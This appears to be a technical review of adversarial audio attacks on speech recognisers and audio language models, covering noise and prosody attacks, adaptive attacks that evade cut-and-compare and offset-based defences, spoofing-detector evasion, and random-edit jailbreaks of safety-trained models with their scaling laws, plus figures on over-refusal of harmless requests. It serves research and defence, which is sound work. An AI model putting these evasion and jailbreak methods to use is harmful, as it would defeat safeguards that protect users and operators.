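Changes to prosody work better than added noise when the audio is played aloud in a room, although both lose much of their effect. At 50 cm, 56.8% of the *SMACK* recordings still produced the target transcript, compared with 23.6% for the noise attack. At two metres, the rates fell to 30.4% and 4.7%. Some of this loss would affect any speech, since recognisers correctly transcribed only 56.7% of ordinary speech clips at two metres in the same room.

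*PhantomSound* has the harder task of playing a sound at the right moment while someone is speaking. Guo and colleagues optimised each sound over several delays, 100 ms apart, but the attack's success rate still fell steadily as the delay grew. Voice assistants were also harder to attack than the speech recognisers behind them. When a loudspeaker played the speech and the added sound together, Google Home followed the attacker's chosen command in 11 of 25 trials and Amazon Echo in 16.

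Four sounds made for one man's commands were mixed into commands from 100 other people, and produced a wrong transcript for 98% of the men and 74% of the women. They produced the attacker's chosen transcript less often, with a success rate above 50% for men and below 40% for women. The wrong transcripts may occur simply because the sounds drown out part of a short word, in which case a random scrap of speech at the same loudness would cause nearly as many.

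The two listening tests measure different things. In *PhantomSound*'s test, 20 volunteers pretended to give a command while the added sound played. At short range most of them heard it, but fewer than half thought it was abnormal, and at two metres about 10% did. The speaker already knows what the command was, so the attack only has to avoid suspicion.

The attack in *SMACK* succeeds only if people still hear the original words. In a listening test, 168 participants made errors on 4.68% of the words in the attack recordings, compared with 2.15% for the originals and 18.8% for a noise attack. They rated the naturalness of the attack recordings at 3.58 out of 5, close to the 3.77 for the originals. This is good evidence that people still hear the original words, but the test used only four recordings of each type.

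A speech generator optimised to fool a recogniser might change the vowels and consonants as well as the prosody. People still hear the original words, which is a useful check against this. But *SMACK* made a recogniser transcribe "like who" as "what's wrong", two phrases with no sounds in common, and it is hard to see how rhythm and pitch alone could do that. Subtle changes in the generated sounds may also contribute, even if listeners don't notice them.

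### Ranking passages of music

In a long recording, an attacker can save queries by first finding the passages that most affect the model's output. Liu and colleagues did this in attacks on music software that recognises different versions of the same song and software that identifies genre. Their black-box attack needs a score for each possible answer, which many commercial services don't return.

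The attack cuts the music into pieces of, for example, half a second. It silences each piece in turn, with a short fade at the edges to avoid clicks, and measures how much worse the model does. If $\ell$ is the model's loss, which rises as its confidence in the correct answer falls, then the importance of a piece $C$ is

$$I(C)=\frac{\ell(\text{music without }C)-\ell(\text{music})}{\text{duration of }C}.$$

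The attack then splits the most important piece into smaller ones, measures their importance and repeats. For a 30-second clip, the first round takes 61 queries, one for the original and one for each of the 60 pieces.

Silencing one piece at a time can miss passages that are important together. If a song repeats its chorus, silencing one copy may hardly change the model's output because the other copy remains. Each copy would then get a low importance score, even though changing both might be the most effective edit.

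After ranking the pieces, the attack replaces the most important one using infilling, which also produces seamless edits in faked speech. A music generator could fill the gap with many different passages, and a list of numbers determines which one it creates. An evolutionary search draws a random batch of these lists, queries the model with the music each one produces, and draws the next batch from near the best ones. If the model's answer doesn't change, the attack moves on to the next most important piece, up to a limit of 1,000 queries.

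| Attack (black-box) | Success, song versions | Success, genre | Listener rating, song versions | Listener rating, genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MAIA* | 80.1% | 77.9% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Noise, natural evolution strategies | 70.2% | 65.7% | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Noise, zeroth-order optimisation | 74.9% | 72.4% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A rating of 5 means listeners notice no difference from the original, so a typical *MAIA* edit is noticeable, but less noticeable than the noise. A white-box version, which uses gradients to find and change the passages, succeeded about 93% of the time and got ratings of 4.0 and 3.8.

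The success rates are hard to reconcile with the accuracy reported in the same paper. Liu and colleagues define success as the share of test recordings that the model gets wrong, so a 77.9% success rate for the genre attack should mean an accuracy of 22.1% or less. But they report that accuracy fell from 82.8% to 60.1%. The two figures may come from different sets of recordings. Until that is clear, the comparison with the noise attacks is more informative than the rates themselves, if all the attacks were scored the same way.

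The paper also doesn't measure how much ranking helps on its own. Comparing the attack with a version that regenerates randomly chosen passages under the same query limit would show how much of its success comes from finding the right place rather than from the evolutionary search.

### Why the best place to edit differs between models

An edit chosen by querying one model may not fool another. Abdullah and colleagues estimated that 87% of the words edited to fool Google's recogniser for phone calls would also fool DeepSpeech, but only 3% of those edited for DeepSpeech would fool Google's. They recommend preparing edits against the strongest available recogniser.

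The researchers calculated these figures and did not run the edited words through the second recogniser for this table. They took the average mean squared error needed to fool each recogniser and counted an edit as transferable if its error was at least as large as the second recogniser's average. This assumes that recognisers differ only in how much error they tolerate. If the first recogniser relies mainly on frequencies below 1,000 Hz and the second on those above, an edit could exceed the second's average without changing any frequency it uses.

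Recognisers probably differ in which parts of the sound they use. The original DeepSpeech and DeepSpeech 2 have related designs but take in different features, and editing a single phoneme disrupted many more words in the original. Training also matters. Google's recogniser for phone calls, which was trained on noisy recordings, took stronger edits to fool than its standard one. A recogniser trained on such recordings has already had to transcribe speech without faint frequencies.

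A recogniser's response to unclear speech also affects where an attacker can edit. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Google often returned nothing, while Amazon always returned some words. An edit in the middle of a word might therefore produce a useful wrong word on Amazon but no answer on Google, so an attacker targeting Google would try a different part of the word.

All the speech recognisers tested here date from 2023 or earlier, and companies update their services regularly, so the query counts describe the services of that time. The effect of noisy training suggests that an attacker would need stronger edits against recognisers trained on more varied speech, but it doesn't show which sounds to change. To test directly whether recognisers share weak points, researchers could apply the same edit to every phoneme of the same sentences, one at a time, and compare which edits change each recogniser's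 transcript. If the weak points were mostly the same, an attacker could find them on a public model and use them on a private one. Otherwise the attacker would have to query each target separately.

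## Cutting and splicing as a test for adversarial noise

A defender can test a suspicious recording for adversarial noise by editing it and checking whether the transcript changes. Adversarial noise depends on precisely adjusting thousands of samples. Cutting the recording short or shifting it by a few milliseconds can undo that adjustment, but a recogniser still transcribes ordinary speech correctly after the same edit.

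### Noise that produces a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made Mozilla's DeepSpeech write any sentence they chose by adding quiet noise to a recording. They had white-box access and searched for noise $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|^2+c\,\ell(x+\delta,t)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \max_n|\delta[n]|\le\tau .$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $t$ is the target sentence, and $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that DeepSpeech, a CTC model, assigns to the target. The first term keeps the noise quiet, the second pushes the transcript towards the target, and $c$ sets the balance between them. The software follows the gradient for up to 5,000 steps. Whenever the noise produces the target transcript, the software lowers the limit $\tau$ and searches for quieter noise, until it can find none that works.

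The attack worked on all 100 recordings, with ten wrong target sentences for each. On average, the noise peaked 31 decibels below the original sound's peak, or at about 3% of its height. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking, but they did not run a listening test.

Longer targets needed louder noise, by about 0.1 decibels for each extra character. DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters a second, one for each time step, and reaching that rate took noise only 18 decibels quieter than the speech. Making the model output nothing was easiest, with noise more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech.

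Adding random noise too faint to affect the transcript of normal speech made the attack fail, and so did playing the recordings through a loudspeaker.

### Comparing the first half with the whole

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, built a test on this kind of fragility. The recogniser transcribes the whole recording and then the first half alone. The software compares the transcript of the half with the same number of words from the start of the full transcript. A large difference suggests adversarial noise. "Temporal dependency" refers to the way each stretch of speech is related to the stretches around it.

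The table shows DeepSpeech's transcripts of one ordinary recording and of recordings with noise for three target sentences.

| Recording | Transcript of the whole | Transcript of the first half | Words that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | then good bye said the rats and they went home | then good bye said the raps | 1 of 6 |
| Short target | hey google | he is | 2 of 2 |
| Medium target | this is an adversarial example | thes on adequate | 3 of 3 |
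| Long target | hey google please cancel my medical appointment | he goes cancer | 3 of 3 |

The ordinary recording has a word error rate of 17%, probably because the cut damaged the end of "rats", and the other three have 100%. The test needs a threshold because ordinary speech can also score above zero.

Cutting off the end of a recording leaves nearly every frame in the first half unchanged. The transcript of that half still changes because DeepSpeech processes audio backwards as well as forwards, so its output for the first half also depends on later sounds. Adversarial noise that relies on those later sounds stops working when they are removed. Ordinary speech is less affected because the sounds of each word are still there.

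The test ranked a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random ordinary one 93.6% of the time on Mozilla's Common Voice and 93.0% on LibriSpeech. A small neural network trained to tell the two kinds of recording apart scored 71.2% and 64.5%. Keeping four fifths of the recording and counting wrong characters raised the test's LibriSpeech score to 96.9%. The test also flagged every song in a set with hidden commands, but that result means little without a false-alarm rate for ordinary songs.

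The test is designed for noise computed for one whole recording, and it would probably miss many other attacks on speech recognisers because the two transcripts would still agree. If an audio edit damages a word in the first half, the recogniser is likely to make the same mistake in both transcripts. A universal segment that mutes Whisper would leave both transcripts empty.

### Attacks that survive the cut

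An adaptive attack is one whose designer knows about the defence and tries to get around it. Yang and colleagues tried three.

The segment attack adds noise only to the part of the recording that the test transcribes separately. It succeeded for 2% of 50 recordings in each of the two collections. In one example, the target was "this is an adversarial example" and the speaker's sentence ended in "lost in reverie". DeepSpeech transcribed the result as "this is an adversarial losin ver". The attack was unlikely to succeed because it leaves the speech in the second half unchanged, and the recogniser still transcribes that speech. Its low success rate is therefore poor evidence that the test is strong.

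The concatenation attack computes noise for each half of the audio separately, then splices the halves together. One pair of halves produced "this is an" and "adversarial example" when transcribed separately. Spliced together, they produced "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift", which is close to what the speaker said.

The combination attack computes noise for the whole recording and a shortened version at the same time, with a target for each. The table shows how often the test, using word errors, ranked a randomly chosen recording made this way above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%.

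| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Test keeps 1/2 | Test keeps 2/3 | Test keeps 3/4 | Test keeps a random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 60.7% | 95.7% | 94.3% | 88.9% |
| 1/2 and 2/3 | 63.3% | 53.6% | 94.2% | 80.1% |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 66.5% | 65.3% | 63.3% | 78.5% |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 | 73.6% | 72.3% | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| Random, 20% to 80% | 88.0% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 87.3% |

When the attacker expects the cut, the test is not much better than guessing. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the cut at random, which kept detection above 73%. But the last row is suspicious because an attacker who prepares for random cuts should do well against them, and this one did badly. That suggests the search for adversarial noise was not working properly.

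*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined the test for a similar reason. The attack had no limit on loudness, so it should always succeed eventually, because it can drown out the speech completely. The researchers could not inspect the original attack code, so they wrote their own version. It computes noise for the whole recording and its first quarter, half and three quarters at the same time, and makes the noise quieter only when every transcript matches its target exactly.

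This version produced the target sentence and evaded the test every time, even with random cuts. The median peak of the noise rose from 41 to 46 on a scale with 65,536 levels, an increase of 1 decibel, which hardly anyone would notice. The attack matched exactly while the ordinary recording about rats did not, so a successful attack can look more consistent than real speech.

Liu and Ditzler, in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, also published in 2020, found a way to evade the test without preparing for particular cuts. At each time step, part of DeepSpeech combines the current input $x_t$ with a memory $h_t$ of neighbouring steps, using weights $W$ and $U$. Liu and Ditzler added a term to the attack's objective:

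$$\sum_t\left(\|Uh_t\|^2-\|Wx_t\|^2\right).$$

Making this sum small forces the model to rely on the current sound more than on its memory, so removing later sound affects the transcript less. Given half of one recording with noise made this way, DeepSpeech wrote "this is an adversai", while with noise from the 2018 attack it wrote "the man everycont oude". The test's success at ranking recordings fell from 93.6% to 66.2%.

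They report that their noise was 30 decibels below the speech, compared with 45 for the 2018 attack. The difference may be smaller, because Carlini and Wagner gave an average of 31 decibels and 45 was the quiet end of their range. The attack was also a little less accurate, with a word error rate against the target of 21%, up from 13%.

The test still has a better reputation than these results justify. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) called it promising a year after the successful attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists it among the defences for speech recognisers, but its entry does not mention that anyone has broken it.

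### Ten milliseconds of silence

*Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (Dörr, Markert and colleagues, 2020) showed that adding a short silence to the start of a recording can also break adversarial noise. The researchers placed between 0 and 800 samples of silence, at most a twentieth of a second, before recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. For each length, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn DeepSpeech's transcript into the target. The count rose from zero without silence to as many as 30 with it.

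With 320 or 640 samples of silence, however, the attack worked again. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, so these silences, like the sound that mutes Whisper, delay the later frames without changing their contents. After 160 samples of silence, every frame starts halfway between two of the old starting points and contains a combination of samples that the attacker never tested.

The shift has little effect on ordinary speech because a vowel sounds much the same 10 ms later. Adversarial noise can differ completely from one sample to the next, and the attack tunes it to one particular set of frames. When Dörr and colleagues shifted recordings by 160 samples, the model's input features changed more for an adversarial recording than for the original. With noise made for another recogniser, Google's Lingvo, the errors rose and fell every 512 samples, which is that model's frame step.

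Frame alignment may also explain part of the result of the concatenation attack. The attacker computed the noise for the second half as if that half started at sample 0. Unless the splice fell on a multiple of 320 samples, the frames no longer lined up with the noise.

Dörr and colleagues made the noise resistant by varying the offset while computing it. At each step, the software picks a random number $R$ from 1 to 320, puts $320-R$ zeros before the recording and $R$ after it, calculates the gradient, and discards the part that belongs to the zeros. After $N$ steps, the expected number of different offsets is

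$$320\left(1-\left(\tfrac{319}{320}\right)^N\right),$$

which is about 306 for 1,000 steps. With the loudness limit unchanged, three of four test recordings then gave the exact target at every offset, and the fourth was never wrong by more than one character.

A defence that shifts each recording by a random few milliseconds would therefore stop the 2018 attack but not this one. The new noise was still unreliable when played through the air. With a loudspeaker 10 cm from the microphone, the transcripts differed from the targets by an average of 22.7 characters, down from 28.2 without the random offsets. The targets averaged only 38 characters. DeepSpeech also transcribed the original speech poorly in this room, so it is unclear from this test how much of the error came from the noise.

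### Clips and splices inside a spoofing detector

Some software cuts and splices every recording as a matter of routine. Many spoofing detectors accept only one length of input, so the software clips recordings that are too long. If a recording is too short, it copies a piece from the start and joins it to the end. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *SA*, call this self-splicing and write the two edits as

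$$C(x,p,l)=x[p:p+l],\qquad S(x,l)=x\oplus x[0:l],$$

where $p$ is the starting sample and $l$ the length of the piece.

They computed noise that makes synthetic speech pass as real and tested whether it still worked after these edits. The noise was made for 3.5-second recordings. RawNet is a detector that takes in the raw waveform, and the table shows how often the noise fooled other versions of it with input lengths from 2.5 to 4.5 seconds.

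| Input length | Edit | Noise made on one network | Noise made on three networks | Sliding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | clip | 0.1% | 16.9% | 57.8% |
| 3.0 s | clip | 4.8% | 21.9% | 47.3% |
| 3.5 s | none | 35.8% | 32.3% | 42.8% |
| 4.0 s | self-splice | 1.5% | 13.1% | 45.9% |
| 4.5 s | self-splice | 0.2% | 53.8% | 71.8% |

Noise made on one network fooled that network 92.9% of the time but almost never worked after clipping or splicing. The paper attributes this drop to the edits, but the networks also differed. In that column, the 3.5-second network is the attacked network at a different stage of training, and the others are separate networks with different weights.

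The self-spliced recordings give a reason for doubt, because splicing leaves the original recording at sample 0, with its frames aligned and all of its noise present, yet success fell to 1.5% and 0.2%. The new join may have made the detector more likely to label the recording fake, but the drop could equally be due to the detector having different weights from the attacker's network. A cleaner experiment would clip a recording, splice it back to 3.5 seconds and test it on the network that the attacker used.

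The edits did less damage to noise made for LCNN, a detector that uses frequency features. That noise fooled LCNN networks of other lengths 48% to 75% of the time.

The sliding attack is designed for cuts at unknown places. It uses three networks of different lengths, takes up to eight overlapping pieces of the recording for each length that needs an edit, adds up to five slightly noisy copies of each piece, and combines all the gradients. This raised the average success rate on RawNet from 27.6% to 53.1%. In the two multi-network columns, only the 3.0-second and 4.0-second rows involve entirely new networks, and success rose a lot in both.

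The noisy copies may contribute more to the attack's success than the sliding pieces it is named after. Average success was 40.2% without the pieces and 35.5% without the noisy copies. The final version also used louder noise than the version it improves on, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

### What knowing about the defence costs an attacker

Cutting is one of many changes that can disturb adversarial noise, along with rounding the samples, smoothing the waveform and compressing the file. Attackers have found ways to make the noise survive nearly all of them, but some of these ways make it much louder and so easier for listeners to notice. The table compares how much louder the noise had to be in attacks on DeepSpeech. The figures for MP3 and random noise come from Carlini and Wagner, and those for rounding, smoothing and sampling rate come from Yang and colleagues' tests on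 LibriSpeech.

| Defence | Extra loudness for an attacker who knows about it |
|---|---|
| Round samples to multiples of 256 | 25 dB |
| MP3 compression | about 15 dB |
| Halve the sampling rate, then restore it | 15 dB |
| Median smoothing | 12 dB |
| Add faint random noise | about 10 dB |
| Compare the first part with the whole | 1 dB |
| Shift by part of a frame | none, in a test of four recordings |

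By this measure, cutting and shifting are the weakest defences in the table. The 25 decibels for rounding is probably too high, because Yang and colleagues' attack changes samples in whole steps of 256, even though a sample near a rounding boundary needs only a small change to round differently. A better attack might reduce that figure, just as a better attack defeated the cutting test.

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) generalised the comparison of transcripts. Its software changes a recording $x$ into $g(x)$ and flags the recording if the transcripts of $x$ and $g(x)$ differ by more than a threshold. The changes that worked best against attackers who knew about the defence reduce speech to a compact description, such as a mel spectrogram, and rebuild the sound from it. This makes sense because rebuilding discards much of the fine detail that adversarial noise needs.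 But Hussain and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, designed both the defence and the attacks on it, so testing it against independent attacks would give stronger evidence.

Randomising a transformation helps more against attackers who can see only the model's outputs (black-box access) than against those who can see inside the model (white-box access). Chen and colleagues tested 22 transformations for speaker recognition. Most failed against adaptive attacks, but most of the randomised ones held up against black-box attacks. Random changes make the model's outputs inconsistent, which makes a black-box attacker's estimate of the gradient less accurate. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient for many random edits and combine the results, as Dörr and colleagues did with offsets.

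*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tested defences for audio language models. Full-strength noise reduction stopped all the attacks that the researchers had played aloud and recorded, but 70% of the original files still worked. EnCodec, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds sound, stopped nearly all attacks. However, attacks survived time shifts when the researchers included such shifts in the optimisation.

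*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) suggests that filtering out high frequencies could be an effective defence for Whisper against prepended sounds. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) is less encouraging. Its attack changes the features of speech and rebuilds the sound with a vocoder, so the change is part of the voice rather than noise added on top. Recordings made against Whisper small also fooled the tiny and large versions when those had defences, while people transcribed them with a word error rate of only 5.47%. In *IO-RAE* (2026), a method for protecting private recordings, altered speech still produced wrong transcripts nearly 100% of the time after seven kinds of processing, which included smoothing and MP3 compression but no cutting or splicing.

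No published work appears to have tested the first-half comparison on Whisper or a similar recogniser. False alarms could be more common than with DeepSpeech, because a shorter recording leaves Whisper with more silent padding, which can cause it to output words that nobody spoke. A useful test would first measure how often the two transcripts disagree for ordinary speech. It would then compute adversarial noise meant to work across many random cuts and shifts at once, and report how loud that noise has to be before the transcripts agree.

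Until someone runs such a test, a defender can learn more from a changed transcript than from an unchanged one. If a small cut changes the transcript, and this rarely happens when the recogniser hears ordinary speech, the defender has good reason to reject the recording or ask the speaker to repeat it. If the transcript stays the same, the recording may be genuine, or its maker may have prepared for the cut by adding about 1 decibel more noise. The comparison can still catch old attack recordings and attackers who don't know about it, and it needs only one extra transcription.

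## Random audio edits and safety-trained audio language models

An audio language model can recognize every word of an edited recording and still respond differently than it would to the original. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. If a person can still make out a harmful request after an edit, the model should refuse it.

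Most studies measure the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. An edit can lower this share by making the model refuse more often or by garbling the speech so much that the model no longer understands the request. An increase is easier to interpret, because a model can hardly give a detailed answer to a request it did not understand.

### One fixed edit at a time

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, turned 4,700 harmful questions into synthetic speech and applied 20 fixed edits to each recording. The edits changed the emphasis, speed, intonation or pitch, added background noise, laughter or screaming, or gave the voice a celebrity's accent. A separate model judged the answers, and an answer counted only if it was harmful and longer than 50 words.

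The researchers also classed the questions as explicit or implicit, according to how openly threatening they were. The table shows results for the 2,497 explicit questions, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Harmful answers, unedited | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | 28.6 (machine noise) | 22.9 (faster speech) |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | 21.4 (emphasis) | 27.6 (intonation) |
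| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | 7.9 (higher pitch, celebrity accent) | 8.1 (screaming) |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | 5.6 (intonation) | 0.5 (faster speech) |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | 5.5 (screaming) | 2.2 (machine noise) |
| BLSP | 47.5% | 4.0 (laughter) | 13.6 (intonation) |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | 1.5 (several edits) | 0.4 (laughter, screaming) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | 1.1 (faster speech) | 7.7 (crowd noise) |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | 0.2 (faster speech) | 13.6 (higher pitch) |

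Each model answered each question once. With about 2,500 questions, a rate near 31% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance could explain a change of one or two points but not a change of 20. Even two sizes of the same model can react differently. The three intonation edits lowered SALMONN-7B's rate by at least 25 points, while one of them raised SALMONN-13B's by 11.7 points.

The edits hardly affected GPT-4o-Audio, the only closed model in the test. The largest rise from any edit was 1.7 points, on the implicit questions. The researchers tested this model on a smaller sample to save money. If that sample was the set of 262 explicit questions from a later experiment, a rise of 1.5 points would amount to four extra harmful answers.

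A model that does not react to edits can still be unsafe. BLSP gave harmful answers to nearly half of the explicit questions when the audio was unedited.

To find out why the models differ, Cheng and colleagues plotted the internal values of three of them on two-dimensional maps, where recordings that a model represents similarly lie close together. In all three models' audio encoders, recordings were grouped by edit, regardless of the question asked. Edits rarely made Qwen2-Audio more compliant. By layer 8 of its language model, the recordings were grouped according to meaning instead, and by layer 31 the edited versions lay close to the originals. In MiniCPM-o-2.6, this regrouping began earlier but was never complete. In SALMONN-7B, the recordings were still grouped by edit at layer 31.

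The researchers conclude that robust models filter out the edit in their later layers. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three models, which also differ in their training. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers less often with 19 of the 20 edits, so the edits still affected its output. A stronger test would remove the trace of the edit from SALMONN-7B's later layers and check whether its rate of harmful answers returned to normal.

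Qwen2-Audio resisted each edit separately, but this gave it little protection against combined edits. The researchers made 32 versions of each of the 262 questions, each with a different combination of edits, and counted a question as a success if any version got a harmful answer. The success rate rose from 13.3% to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio, from 31.6% to 85.1% for SALMONN-7B, and from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o-Audio. But this compares 32 attempts with one, and a model that chooses its words partly at random might also answer the unedited question if asked repeatedly.

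### Thousands of random attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) included the missing control. The study used 159 harmful requests and sent each model up to thousands of randomly edited versions of each one. Unlike a query-guided search, this method doesn't use the model's earlier answers to choose the next edit.

The audio edits changed the speed, pitch and volume of recordings of human speech and added background sounds. The text edits scrambled, capitalised or replaced letters, and the image edits varied the appearance of a picture containing the written request. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer within 7,200 attempts.

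| Model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 67% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 33% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 25% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 46% | 71% |
| DiVA | – | – | 87% |

Image attacks succeeded least often on every model that the researchers tested with more than one kind of input. Audio attacks succeeded more often than text attacks on the two Gemini models but less often on GPT-4o. These differences depend partly on which edits the researchers chose for each kind of input, so they don't show that any kind is inherently safer.

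To measure the effect of repetition alone, the researchers sent each unedited recording 500 times. Random edits succeeded three times as often on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro. But a single type of edit, applied once, raised the success rate by at most about 5 percentage points. The models gave almost no harmful answers to very fast speech, probably because they could no longer understand it.

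With this many attempts, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If a judge wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about half of all requests would have at least one false success within 7,200 attempts. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every apparent success by hand.

### How small odds add up

As the earlier example of an attacker with 100 tries showed, a small effect per attempt is compatible with a large effect over many. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

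$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

With $p=0.1\%$, this reaches 99.9% after 7,200 attempts.

The measured success rates rise more slowly than this formula suggests. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate $A(N)$, averaged over all requests, roughly follows a power law:

$$-\log A(N)=a\,N^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and type of input. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies $-\log A$ by the same factor. If all requests had the same odds $p$, then $-\log A$ would be close to $(1-p)^N$ for large $N$, which shrinks exponentially and soon becomes negligible.

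*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. Some requests are far harder to get answered than others, and the hardest ones keep the average success rate down long after the easy ones have succeeded. In an invented example, five requests have chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% per attempt, which average 2.2%. The table compares them with five requests that each have a 2.2% chance.

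| Attempts | Average success, equal odds | Average success, unequal odds | $-\log A$, unequal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.81 |
| 10 | 20% | 15% | 1.89 |
| 100 | 89% | 35% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 75% | 0.29 |

When the odds of success vary across requests, $-\log A$ falls by roughly half with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is close to a power law. If all requests have the same odds, nearly all of them have succeeded after a few hundred attempts. In both cases, the attempts on any one request are independent.

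More generally, let $g(p)$ describe how the odds are distributed over the requests. The share of requests still unanswered after $N$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^N g(p)\,dp .$$

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this integral shrinks in proportion to $N^{-b}$ if $g(p)$ is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero. For example, if $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $b=1$ and the integral is $1/(N+1)$, so doubling the attempts roughly halves the share left.

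They checked this explanation on the Best-of-N data. The curve for each request was exponential, as the formula for one request predicts, and most models had enough very hard requests for the average curve to follow a power law. The exception, Llama 3 8B, gave a harmful answer to every request within the permitted attempts, so it had no group of very hard requests and its average rose faster than a power law.

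Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation. In tests on five open text models, the exponent $b$ drifted as the number of attempts grew. In Biroli's model of the attack, very hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, so $b$ slowly rises and the attack eventually succeeds more often than a fixed power law predicts. Biroli did not test audio. In the 2024 study, power laws fitted to the first 1,000 audio attempts predicted the success rate after 7,200 with an average error of 2.5 points. The drift may therefore matter little over that range, but a forecast for millions of attempts would be much less certain.

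### A recording that worked once

Most of the successful recordings rarely worked again. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful inputs again, the models gave harmful answers on average 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The median for audio was only about 2%, so a few recordings that worked often raised the average.

This suggests that many successes depended on random sampling of the model's words. An edit may raise the probability of a harmful answer from almost zero to only 2%.

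The edits also rarely carried over to other requests. Of 480 random combinations tested on all the requests, none worked on more than 4% of them, for either Gemini 1.5 Flash or Pro. Slightly speeding up a successful recording before applying the same edits made it about a tenth as reliable. A universal segment, by contrast, works on nearly every recording, but computing one requires access to at least part of the model.

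### Edits compared with wording and speaking style

The models in the 2024 study are now old, but Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models, including the newer Qwen3-Omni, Fun-Audio-Chat and MOSS-Audio, in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*. They compared random edits with other ways of changing a spoken request, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in synthetic speech. They tested no closed models, and the closed models in the two earlier studies all date from 2024.

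The signal edits included changing the speed, pitch or volume, adding background noise, echo or silence, and compressing the audio. To check that the requests could still be understood, the researchers transcribed edited recordings with Whisper large-v3. The average word error rate was 1.9% in a sample of 160. In the main experiment, they replaced recordings with an error rate above 25%.

This check is useful, but Whisper is a stand-in for human listeners, and it often recognises speech in continuous noise better than they do. It can also exaggerate the damage. In a separate check of 40 Italian recordings, 36 passed, but the average error rate was 29.2%. One or two transcripts that ran much longer than the speech could explain this, though the speech synthesiser may also have failed.

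The table gives the average share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The last row gives the share of harmless requests that the models refused.

| Change to the request | Attempts | No defence | Input guard | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Openly telling the model to comply | 1 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 1 | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
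| Surrounding it with harmless requests | 1 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Signal edits | 20 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Speaking style and language | 20 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| *Harmless requests refused* | 1 | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

Signal edits roughly tripled the rate of harmful answers over 20 attempts, while role-play produced a higher rate with one attempt. The first of the 20 attempts used the unedited recording, so the other 19 added 15.2 percentage points. Random sampling can't explain this increase because the models always picked the most probable token, so sending the same recording again should have produced the same answer.

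The judge was a language model, and its mistakes could have inflated the rates for 20 attempts. But Qwen3-Omni's success rate with signal edits was only 1%, and it would have been higher if the judge had often mistaken refusals for harmful answers.

Changing the speaking style had the highest success rate. This attack varied the speaker's accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, but most of the recordings were also translations into other languages, and safety training may work less well in some of those languages. Testing the attack only in English would show how much the voice itself contributes.

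The averages also hide large differences between models. Signal edits raised Audio Flamingo 3's rate from 22% to 62%, while role-play lowered it to 5%. Qwen3-Omni showed the opposite pattern, at 1% for signal edits and 45% for role-play. Testing a model with only one of these methods could therefore be very misleading about its safety.

Feng and colleagues also timed each attack. Signal edits took an average of 58.5 seconds per request, compared with 11.9 for role-play and 3.3 for an unedited request. Editing the recordings one after another took more than half of the 58.5 seconds, and an attacker could save much of the editing time by working on them in parallel.

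### What the defences cost

The input guard, VoiceShield, is a classifier that screens each recording before the model receives it. It blocked nearly all the openly manipulative requests but few of the successful signal edits. This may be partly because an attacker with 20 versions of a request needs only one to get past both the guard and the model.

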